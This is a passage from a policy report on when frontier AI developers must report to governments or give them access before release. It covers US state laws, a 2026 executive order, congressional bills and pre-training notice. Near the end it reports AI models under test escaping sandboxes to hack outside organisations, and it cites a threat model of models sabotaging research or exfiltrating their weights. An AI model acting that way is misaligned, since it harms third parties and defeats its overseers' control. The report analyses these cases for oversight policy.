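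### Three states, one set of timing words

California's law comes closest to a template for the other two states' laws. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

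Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. A system card with this information meets the requirement, so a company that already publishes one may have little to add.

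Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A limited release to selected customers therefore triggers the duty to publish. Use inside the company does not, and neither does access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The exception for evaluation is sensible because developers could hardly publish a summary of outside tests before the testers had access.

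The law requires no lead time, because a developer can publish the report "concurrently" with the model's release. The developer posts the report on its own website instead of submitting it to an agency, so no official has a duty to examine it. If a developer breaks the law, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, but by then the model is probably in use.

The rule on changes to a company's safety framework is even looser. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, but they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and their reasons. A developer could apparently relax a risk threshold, release a model under the relaxed version and publish the change a few weeks later. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments on the day of release and could not make materially misleading statements about its compliance.

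New York adopted the same timing as California after a renegotiation. The governor signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) replaces the original article and repeats California's phrase "before, or concurrently with, deploying". A large developer that fails to publish the report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Even $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of the annual revenue a developer must have to count as "large" under the Act, so the fine alone is unlikely to delay a valuable launch.

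One New York provision does apply before release. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This wording seems to cover training, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, with nothing about the model's safety. A developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The state office that administers the Act may consider further reporting requirements through regulation. It could perhaps ask for more useful documents that way, but its power to impose a waiting period is doubtful.

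In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly again requires documents "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a model. Illinois also requires an independent third party to audit large developers every year, which neither California nor New York does. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the audit need not coincide with any particular launch.

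The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers operate across the country and the laws are similar. If so, developers have had little reason under state law to finish their documents before launch day.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The three states also require some reports that don't depend on a release. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. New York has the same rule, except that the state office must agree to any other schedule. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers in Illinois will send regular summaries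 to the state's emergency management agency.

These summaries are the main way a state agency will learn about the risks of an unreleased model, but they have several weaknesses. The duty covers "any assessment", so what the agency receives depends on what the developer chooses to assess. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages internal risks, but the developer writes the framework. The agency also receives a summary instead of the underlying results, and the summary may arrive late. If a developer starts using a new model the day after it sends a summary, nearly three months can pass before the next one, and in California the developer may propose a longer interval if it is reasonable.

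Internal use does not have to stop while an official reads the quarterly summary, so the summary is a form of notification. Its value depends on what the agency can learn from it and pass on to others in government. SB 53 limits access to staff with a specific need to know the information, which protects company secrets but restricts how many people can examine it.

Whether documentation on the day of release is enough depends on what the laws are supposed to achieve. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify their claims. Because the evidence is for later policy, a report on launch day is nearly as useful as one a month earlier.

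But Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has undergone appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment. A report published at the same time as the model can't give them that confidence beforehand. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Not everyone involved in the paper is disinterested, since one of the writers now works at Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the summaries, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

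### How release deadlines affect developers

Legislators have practical reasons to make documents due by the day of release. Developers already test models before launch and publish system cards with them, so a new requirement can build on that routine. A developer that wants to launch also has a strong incentive to finish the required documents.

That incentive may make the documents worse. Launching a frontier model is complicated, and companies are usually in a hurry. If a missing document would delay the launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time, even at the expense of quality. Safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to spend the last days before release writing. A bad result is also most inconvenient then, because repeating a test or investigating an odd finding would postpone the launch. UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests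 how compressed this period can be, although nobody has measured whether reports written under such pressure are worse.

Release deadlines can also direct attention to the wrong stage, since a model can do harm before its release. If the law makes release the main occasion for a safety assessment, staff and officials may treat everything before it as safe. This would be a serious mistake if most of the danger comes from internal use.

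The biggest gap in coverage is models that developers never release. If a company sells a weaker model and keeps its best one for its own research, a rule based only on release requires a report on the weaker model but not on the stronger one. This may not matter if the internal model is two months ahead, but it matters a great deal if that model is more than a year ahead, or if the company's engineers now spend most of their time managing teams of AI agents. Such a lead could develop because companies become more secretive or because AI speeds up their research. A demanding release rule might also widen it by giving companies another reason not to release their strongest models.

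The state summaries of internal-use risk partly close this gap. The European Model Report also partly closes it, because developers must describe how they have used the model, including to develop other models. But that report isn't due until the model goes on the market, so it doesn't help with a model that is only used internally.

### Reports by calendar and the safety buffer

The alternative is to set deadlines by the calendar, so that developers would report on their models every three months, whether or not they had released anything. A milder version would make the report due within, say, a month after each release. Under either rule, a late report would not delay a launch, so developers would have less reason to rush the report.

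A calendar rule could also require a company's next quarterly report to cover any internal model that is substantially more capable than anything the company has released and has been in internal use for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, legislators could apply this duty only above some absolute level of capability and allow a delay of a few months, so that companies would not have to reveal future products. "Substantially more capable" would be hard to define precisely because capability is hard to measure, which is a problem for any capability trigger. A vague definition would let companies argue that the duty did not apply to them.

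Requiring the report before internal use begins would ensure that a document existed before the risk did. But it would put the same pressure on an earlier date, and internal use doesn't always have a clear start. A few researchers may try a checkpoint while training continues, and more staff may get access week by week. Companies would also resist publishing information about models they haven't announced, although they would have less reason to object to a confidential report to an authority.

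A weakness of calendar reporting is that a model can be in use for months before a report covers it. Supporters can respond by proposing a safety buffer, which would require developers to have safeguards strong enough for their current models and any they have a reasonable chance of training over the next several months, ideally six. A report on the current model would then provide some evidence about its successor, because the developer would already have shown that its safeguards could handle a more capable system.

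Suppose a company reports every three months and has one month after each cut-off date to write the report. A new model that enters internal use the day after a cut-off would first appear in a report about four months later. If the authority then takes a month to examine the report, the total delay is about five months. A six-month buffer covers this with about a month to spare.

The buffer only works while progress stays close to what the developer expected. If capabilities began to improve twice as fast, the company would use up six months of expected progress in three months, and the authority would finish its review two months too late. More frequent reports would help. If the company reported monthly, took two weeks to write each report and the authority took two weeks to read it, the longest delay would be about two months. But a sudden jump in capability could still use up the buffer,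 however frequent the reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California must prepare for, and this would do the most to undermine a buffer based on steady progress.

The idea has a precedent in an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Under that version, evaluations before release determined how much security a model needed, but someone could have stolen the model at any time after its training. The arrangement therefore depended on the existing security being good enough for the new model until the company had finished evaluating it.

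The EU Code already requires signatories to provide much of the information a buffer would depend on. In their Frameworks, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached. In the Model Report, they must describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, how its successors may differ, and which new safeguards they plan. The Code also calls for safety margins in judging whether risks are acceptable. An authority could combine these elements by asking whether today's safeguards would be adequate for the model the company expects to have in six months. The Code doesn't directly require developers to answer that question, and they can satisfy the Code with plans for safeguards that don't yet exist.

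The Code also requires developers to update the report on their most capable released models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The exception for an imminent successor saves work on a model that will soon be outdated. But if the launch is repeatedly delayed, the AI Office could be left with an old report on a model that people still use, so it would need to keep track of promised successors.

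### Releases that nobody can undo

The case for calendar reporting is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. If the developer released them the day after a quarterly cut-off, the authority would wait about four months for the first report, and by then thousands of people might have copies. Stronger safeguards wouldn't help much, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it without the developer's filters. The developer would have to argue that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm even without safeguards, and an authority would want to test that argument before the release.

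A mistake is easier to limit when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can add a filter, block an account or withdraw the model, and in the EU the Commission can order a recall. These steps can't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help. But the developer can start with a small group of customers and watch what they do, so a report filed a few weeks after launch could still arrive in time to prevent most of the harm.

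On this view, the delay the EU Code permits looks reasonable for hosted models. It is close to the proposal for a report within a month of release, and a careful report after three weeks may be more useful than a hurried one on launch day. The same delay is hard to defend for open weights, since the full evidence could arrive after the last opportunity to act on it. The Code doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of release. The AI Office has to consider only whether the developer is acting in good faith, and a developer acting in good faith can still release a dangerous model.

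Another argument for asking for documents before release, even when a model can be withdrawn, is practical. A company that wants to launch has a reason to answer the authority's questions quickly. After release, its staff move on to the next model, and an official who finds a problem has to persuade the company to withdraw a product that customers already pay for.

Even if documents were due 30 days before launch, staff would hurry to submit them so that the 30 days could begin. But if the authority could return a poor submission and restart the period, haste would delay the release, and managers would have a reason to get the documents right. Launch-day deadlines also make staff hurry, but they lack this check because nobody outside the company has to approve the report before the model is released.

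Calendar reports could shorten an advance review. An authority that receives quarterly reports would already know the company's methods, safeguards and the results for earlier models, so the submission before a release could focus on what had changed. The reporting and advance-submission requirements would also have to cover the same models. A wait that applies only to releases would give companies more reason to keep a powerful model internal, and the authority would then need the calendar reports to know that the model exists.

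## The United States federal government: 14, 30, 45 or 90 days before release

No US federal statute requires developers to wait before releasing a frontier model. During 2026 the White House, developers and members of Congress have argued about whether the government should see models before release, and for how many days. Their proposals are hard to compare because the periods are measured from different events and the deadlines carry different consequences.

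| Period | Origin | Legal status | Event it precedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Draft executive order, May 2026 | Never signed with this number | Public launch |
| 14 days | Some developers' reported counter-offer, May 2026 | Bargaining position | Public launch |
| Up to 30 days | Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Release to "other trusted partners" |
| 21 days | Secure A.I. Development Act, July 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Entry into interstate or foreign commerce |
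| 45 days | Senate AI Safety Board bill | Blocked on 29 September 2026 | Release |
| 30 days, plus a possible 30 | American AI Security Act, 10 November 2026 | Referred to House committees | First release, or deployment after a substantial modification |

### From 90 days to 30

The bargaining came after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it first to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on a possible order, and an early unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory.

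In May, details of a later draft leaked. According to accounts in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, developers would give the government access 90 days before a public launch, keep it informed about coming models and offer access to their infrastructure. The Pentagon would use the time to examine models with strong security skills, secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws. A source told Reuters that operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, might also get a model before the public. A White House spokesperson dismissed the reports as "speculation".

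CNN reported that some of the companies in the talks wanted the draft's 90 days cut to 14. A group of Republican politicians pushed the other way, writing to President Trump to demand government oversight and approval of "potentially dangerous" systems, which would have required developers to get the government's consent. Fourteen days is much shorter than 90, but most of the outside evaluators whose testing periods are public had only about a week.

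*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House seemed ready to sign the order in late May and had already invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the reduction to 30 days the most significant change in the final version and describes it as a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions.

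The cut from 90 days to 30 was smaller than it looks, because the end of the period also changed. The 90 days in the leaked draft ended at the public launch, and banks and similar organisations might have received the model during that time. The 30 days in the signed order end when the developer releases the model to such partners. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March, to partners on 31 March and to the public on 1 June, the government has it 30 days before the partners and 92 days before the public. That schedule would have satisfied the 90-day draft as well as the signed order.

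A developer can also skip the selected partners or give them the model only a day before the public. The public might then get the model a month or less after the government does. How much the White House conceded therefore depends on how long developers limit a model to selected partners, which the order lets developers decide.

### What the June order provides

The third section of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to consult other officials and set up a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can hack, along with a voluntary framework with developers.

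Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

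The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum. A lead time is a minimum, so strictly speaking the order doesn't set one. A developer that gave the NSA three days would still be within the framework's terms. Summaries often omit this detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes "a window of 30 days". Reports also commonly describe the period as 30 days before release, without mentioning the partners.

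The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, and it doesn't specify whether the time spent deciding counts toward the 30 days. If the NSA took three weeks to decide and the access period began afterward, the developer would wait about seven weeks. If the developer asked while the model was still training, the decision might add no delay. But the finished model could exceed the threshold even if an earlier checkpoint didn't, so someone would have to test again.

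Coverage depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. In practice, so would a very capable model that its developer used only internally, because the 30 days are counted back from a release date and such a model wouldn't have one.

The order also concerns access to the model and doesn't require a safety case, a test report or any other document. Government testers can measure hacking ability without the developer's paperwork, especially if they have their own benchmark. They would have more difficulty judging whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, because they would want to see how the company built and tested them. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results,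 but the order doesn't require them to answer.

Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the NSA finds something alarming on day 29, the order gives it no way to stop the release on day 30. Congress could still mandate a review. The order also leaves existing legal powers in place, and the administration has gone outside the framework to act against models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

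A company deciding whether to volunteer a model has to consider these episodes. It may cooperate because it expects worse treatment otherwise, which would make the framework less voluntary in practice than on paper. Or it may hold back, because showing the government a dangerous capability could lead to a restriction. In a letter that August, a group of Democratic senators asked what process and standards the administration uses to decide when to limit a model's development, release or export. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) argues that clear standards would preserve companies' incentives to build trusted American models while letting the government act quickly on real risks.

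### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later and announced a meeting with industry, but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would begin using the framework. The White House had still not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

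The benchmarks and the thresholds that decide which models the framework covers are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House has kept it from the public (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so the largest developers know roughly what it contained, while smaller developers and outside researchers may not.

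There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to the test, as with SecureBio's private test tasks, and publishing the benchmarks might reveal what the NSA knows about vulnerable systems. These reasons don't justify withholding the procedure. Developers could plan launches much better if they knew how long the NSA takes to designate a model, whether a new checkpoint restarts the 30 days and which agency reports the results, and none of that information would help an attacker.

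Sen. Mark Warner's office raised the same problem on 4 August in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), complaining that basic questions about carrying out the order remained open. The senators had asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

There is little public evidence that anyone has used the framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that talks about the next steps were under way. In September an unnamed senior official told Politico that reviewing models before foreign partners received them had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That suggests government agencies were getting early access to new models. But the official didn't say whether this access came through the framework, how long any review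 lasted, or whether the NSA had designated any model as covered. The public record therefore doesn't show whether 30 days is too long or too short, or whether the period has been used at all.

### Access agreements with the Commerce Department

Developers were already giving the government early access before the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses US CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

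In May 2026 Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to give the government early access through US CAISI. Reuters noticed that the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within days, and ITPro's account gives no reason.

These agreements promise access before release but, as far as is publicly known, do not set a number of days. In practice, US CAISI had about a week with each of two Claude models. This arrangement is flexible, so a minor update could get two days and a new flagship a month. But the agency has to negotiate for time each time with a company that is eager to launch and can decline.

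The June order added a second federal route and put a different agency in charge of it. The NSA's director designates covered models, while NIST is among the bodies that the agencies consult. A developer with a Commerce agreement might therefore deal with two groups of American testers. If they test at the same time and share results, the second group adds little time. If one group waits for the other, or insists on its own secure set-up, the developer could spend more than 30 days on reviews, although no rule requires it to.

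### American tests before British ones

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an official explained that the developers are American and that the government wants to make sure US systems are secure before partners receive the models.

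ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, but that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld its model because of the White House request or for its own reasons. The Astra test doesn't settle this, because US agencies could have tested Astra first and still left the institute time to test it before the launch.

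Consecutive reviews can add a lot of time. Suppose the US agencies take the full 30 days and UK AISI needs eight, the time it had with Claude Opus 4.5. The developer can launch after 30 days if both reviews start together, but only after 38 if UK AISI has to wait for the US agencies to finish. A third consecutive review by a government that also needed eight days would bring the total to 46.

The developer might also keep its launch date. If it had planned 33 days between finishing the model and releasing it, UK AISI would then get only the last three, leaving little time to fix anything the institute finds. The British review would shrink every time the American one overran, without anyone intending it.

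The White House's reason for going first is somewhat persuasive if a model can find flaws in government systems, because each extra copy or account is another chance for a leak. A second team could also build on the first team's results if it received them. But different teams find different problems, and making UK AISI wait delays information that US agencies might want during their own review.

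On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried the Reuters account, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. If the report is right, the two governments can test in parallel again. But the arrangement depends on the administration's informal preferences, which changed twice within about three weeks of public reporting. A statute with a fixed lead time could avoid this uncertainty by allowing other evaluators to work during the same period.

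### The bills by their design

The order can't make the review compulsory, so members of Congress have proposed to do it by statute. The bill from Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, is the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, listed as S. 5061 in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that its main purpose is mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, has summarised its provisions. The Senate bill for an AI Safety Board would have given the government 45 days with a model before release, the longest initial period of the three, but opponents blocked it on 29 September.

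Warner's bill sets the deadline at 21 calendar days before a provider "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" a frontier model. The text (US Senate, 2026) doesn't define that phrase. It could plausibly include a limited release to paying customers, in which case the deadline would come earlier than one based on the public launch. A model that stays inside the company probably wouldn't be covered. The American AI Security Act applies before a model's initial release and before the deployment of a substantially modified model.

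Both bills cover models based on their capabilities. Warner's bill covers any model that performs very well, or "could be modified to exhibit" such performance, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The modification clause matters most for open-weight models, which users can retrain. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, with members from government, industry and independent research, would develop the tests used to determine which models qualify. The Board would have to meet within 120 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests. A developer could therefore have to give the NSA 21 days' access before there was an established way to tell whether its model was covered.

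Reviews under the House bill cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, while the June order covers only hacking.

Warner's 21 days start when the provider gives the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model, including the weights, configuration files and software needed to run it. The NSA could then run as many tests at once as its own computers allow, without the usage caps that slow down outside evaluators. Handing over the weights also creates another place from which someone could steal them. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned that the order could attract attackers by concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems.

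The provision on access doesn't require safety documentation, but Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would require developers to give the NSA information about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, along with the model itself. Of the federal measures whose contents are public in any detail, the bill is the closest to a rule on submitting a safety case, although the information could be much less than a safety case would contain.

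**Clock stops.** Warner's bill has no clock stop and hardly needs one, because the developer may release the model after 21 days even if the NSA hasn't finished. The House bill gives the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model and allows a 30-day extension. An extension is less precise than a clock stop. If a developer needed five days to answer a question, a clock stop would add five days to the wait, while the extension could add up to 30. Because the extension has a fixed limit, though, a developer would know that the evaluation should end within 60 days.

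The two bills differ most in their **default outcome**. Warner's bill doesn't make release depend on the completion of NSA testing, as the law firm King & Spalding observes in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The agency can share security guidance, but developers don't have to follow it. In this report's terms, the bill combines notification with a short waiting period, without giving the NSA power to object at the end.

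The American AI Security Act would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. If the government did not finish its review within 60 days, the developer could deploy anyway. This protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency, but it makes the models that take longest to evaluate the most likely to be deployed without a finished review. A developer might also gain by answering questions slowly. Commerce Department regulations under the bill could perhaps address this, for instance by allowing the NSA to reject incomplete submissions.

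The House bill requires a new review after substantial modifications, so the number of reviews depends on what counts as "substantial". If a company made six such changes a year and each took 30 days to review, it would spend 180 days waiting, or 360 if the NSA used every extension. A company could overlap some of these reviews, but it would also have a strong reason to describe its changes as minor. The testing section of Warner's bill has no separate rule for modified versions, so it is unclear whether an update counts as a new model.

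Under Warner's bill, a provider that fails to give the NSA access to its model on time faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's security guidance. Elsewhere, however, the bill treats that guidance as voluntary and sets no deadline for the NSA to supply it. A provider that gave access a few days late could therefore keep accruing fines until the NSA issued its guidance.

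Before taking action, though, the attorney general must give the provider seven calendar days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. If a company launches without notice, receives a warning ten days later and withdraws the model a week after that, it has apparently cured the violation, even though the public has had the model for 17 days. Withdrawing an open-weight model would come too late, because people could keep the copies they had already downloaded.

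### Bills about incidents and court orders

Other federal proposals rely less on advance access. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the US House of Representatives. It would establish federal oversight of AI development and deployment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, singles out the bill's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Three of the four kinds of incident the bill defines don't require harm to have occurred. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers, with disclosure of who owns them.

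An event or a company's size triggers those duties. An incident report can reach an official quickly, but it doesn't give anyone time to examine a model before release. An authority could at least use a register to identify which companies to watch, which it would also have to do under a lead-time rule.

Anthropic's draft bill relies on the courts instead. Even with early access, officials would need time to turn a worrying test result into evidence a judge would accept, and a review period designed only for testing would not include that time.

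In 2024, before Mythos, a bipartisan group of senators (Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan) proposed the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of the most advanced models before deployment. The Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* compares these evaluations to those of CFIUS, the federal committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. The proposal covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyber ones, so it was considerably broader than the June 2026 order.

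### The arguments over length

Supporters of short and long periods partly have different tasks in mind. If the NSA wants to measure a model's hacking ability with a benchmark it has already built, 14 days may be enough, but it would need longer to design new tests. The 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice take four calendar weeks if there are no holidays. Warner's 21 days contain only 15 weekdays. Thirty days contain 20 to 22, so an evaluation that took 20 business days would leave the developer almost no time to respond to the findings. The 45 days in the AI Safety Board bill would contain at least 31 weekdays, about two working weeks more than the EU's period.

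Repairing vulnerable software is a bigger job, and was the stated reason for the 90 days. A model that finds thousands of flaws creates work for every organisation that uses the affected programs. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are unlikely to have large security teams and might need more than three months.

But a longer exclusive period for the government can also slow these repairs, because hospitals and banks can't use a new model to find flaws in their own systems until they or their suppliers have access to it. Under the June order they would normally get access after the government, so each additional day for the NSA delays them by a day. For these repairs, the sequence of access matters at least as much as the number of days. To address the delay, the order provides for a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate the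 search for vulnerabilities and distribute patches. If it works well, defenders can benefit from a model before they receive it. Warner's bill would go further by letting operators of critical infrastructure test a model's effects on their systems in a secure NSA facility before its public release.

The administration's general argument for a short lead time is that it refuses to stifle innovation with what the order calls "overly burdensome regulation" and wants the best technology deployed quickly against threats. The companies that proposed 14 days presumably had commercial reasons too, because a competitor may launch first during a month's delay.

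Some critics worry more about who controls the period than about its length. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, said that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic, for example, sued to overturn a supply chain risk designation that the Defense Department had given it shortly before the Mythos preview appeared. Mondaq's analysis notes that the order provides no criteria for selecting partners. A shorter period would reduce the opportunities for pressure, but published criteria would address the problem more directly.

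Gottheimer, by contrast, objects to leaving the review to developers' goodwill. In a speech on 17 November, he said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that under a voluntary approach, a major developer can decline to take part, and even a cooperative one may allow too little time to find the risks. A statute could require developers to take part and allow enough time, but the NSA would still need a team able to finish in 30 days, particularly if the model could go ahead when the NSA missed the deadline.

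### Where the legislation stands

None of these bills had become law by mid-November 2026. The American AI Security Act had just gone to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence, and Gottheimer was already discussing what lawmakers could do in the next Congress. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. For now, the voluntary window of up to 30 days is the only government-wide federal provision on early access, though the Commerce Department also has separate agreements with individual developers.

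## Notice and safety cases before a training run

Most of the federal measures of 2026 set deadlines before a model's release or sale, so they don't apply to a model that never leaves its developer. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule based on training runs instead. American companies would have had to report every quarter on any training run of more than 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to begin within the next six months. Companies with very large computing clusters would also have had to report those clusters.

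One purpose was to learn how companies protect their models. The bureau explained that the government could hardly rely on a model without knowing whether it would withstand a cyberattack (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*).

The six months were a planning horizon and did not guarantee any amount of notice. Suppose reports are due on the first of January, April, July and October, and a company intends to start training on 1 June. If it has settled the plan by 1 January, the January report gives the government five months' notice. If it settles the plan on 10 April, the first report covering the run arrives in July, a month after training began. This was a notification rule, because the company does not have to wait for an answer in either case.

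The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025. The order he signed in June 2026 doesn't require developers to report their training plans.

### Why a model can be dangerous before its release

In January 2025, METR gave the main argument for acting earlier, which is that a test just before public release comes too late for some risks. Before release, a thief could steal a powerful model from the company that trained it, or employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers, and METR thought this could happen even during training.

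METR adds that training is harder to reverse than deployment. If a company withdraws a model from public service, outsiders can no longer misuse it, and if staff stop using it, internal misuse ends too. But stopping a training run leaves weights that someone can still steal. The company could delete them, but it would lose an expensive asset. This comparison applies to models kept on a company's own servers. Publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to reverse as training it.

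A model can also get out without being stolen. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. CFG also expects some future systems to keep learning while people use them, so tests due before the end of training would have no clear deadline. It wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

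In 2025 much of this was still a forecast, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a concrete case. An OpenAI model under test used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Anthropic later searched 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A rule requiring documents 30 days before release wouldn't necessarily have covered any of these tests.

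It is less certain that documents filed before training would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has now concluded that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs its models. A safety case written before the incident would probably have relied heavily on the sandbox. An outside reviewer might have found the weakness, or might also have wrongly assumed that the sandbox was enough.

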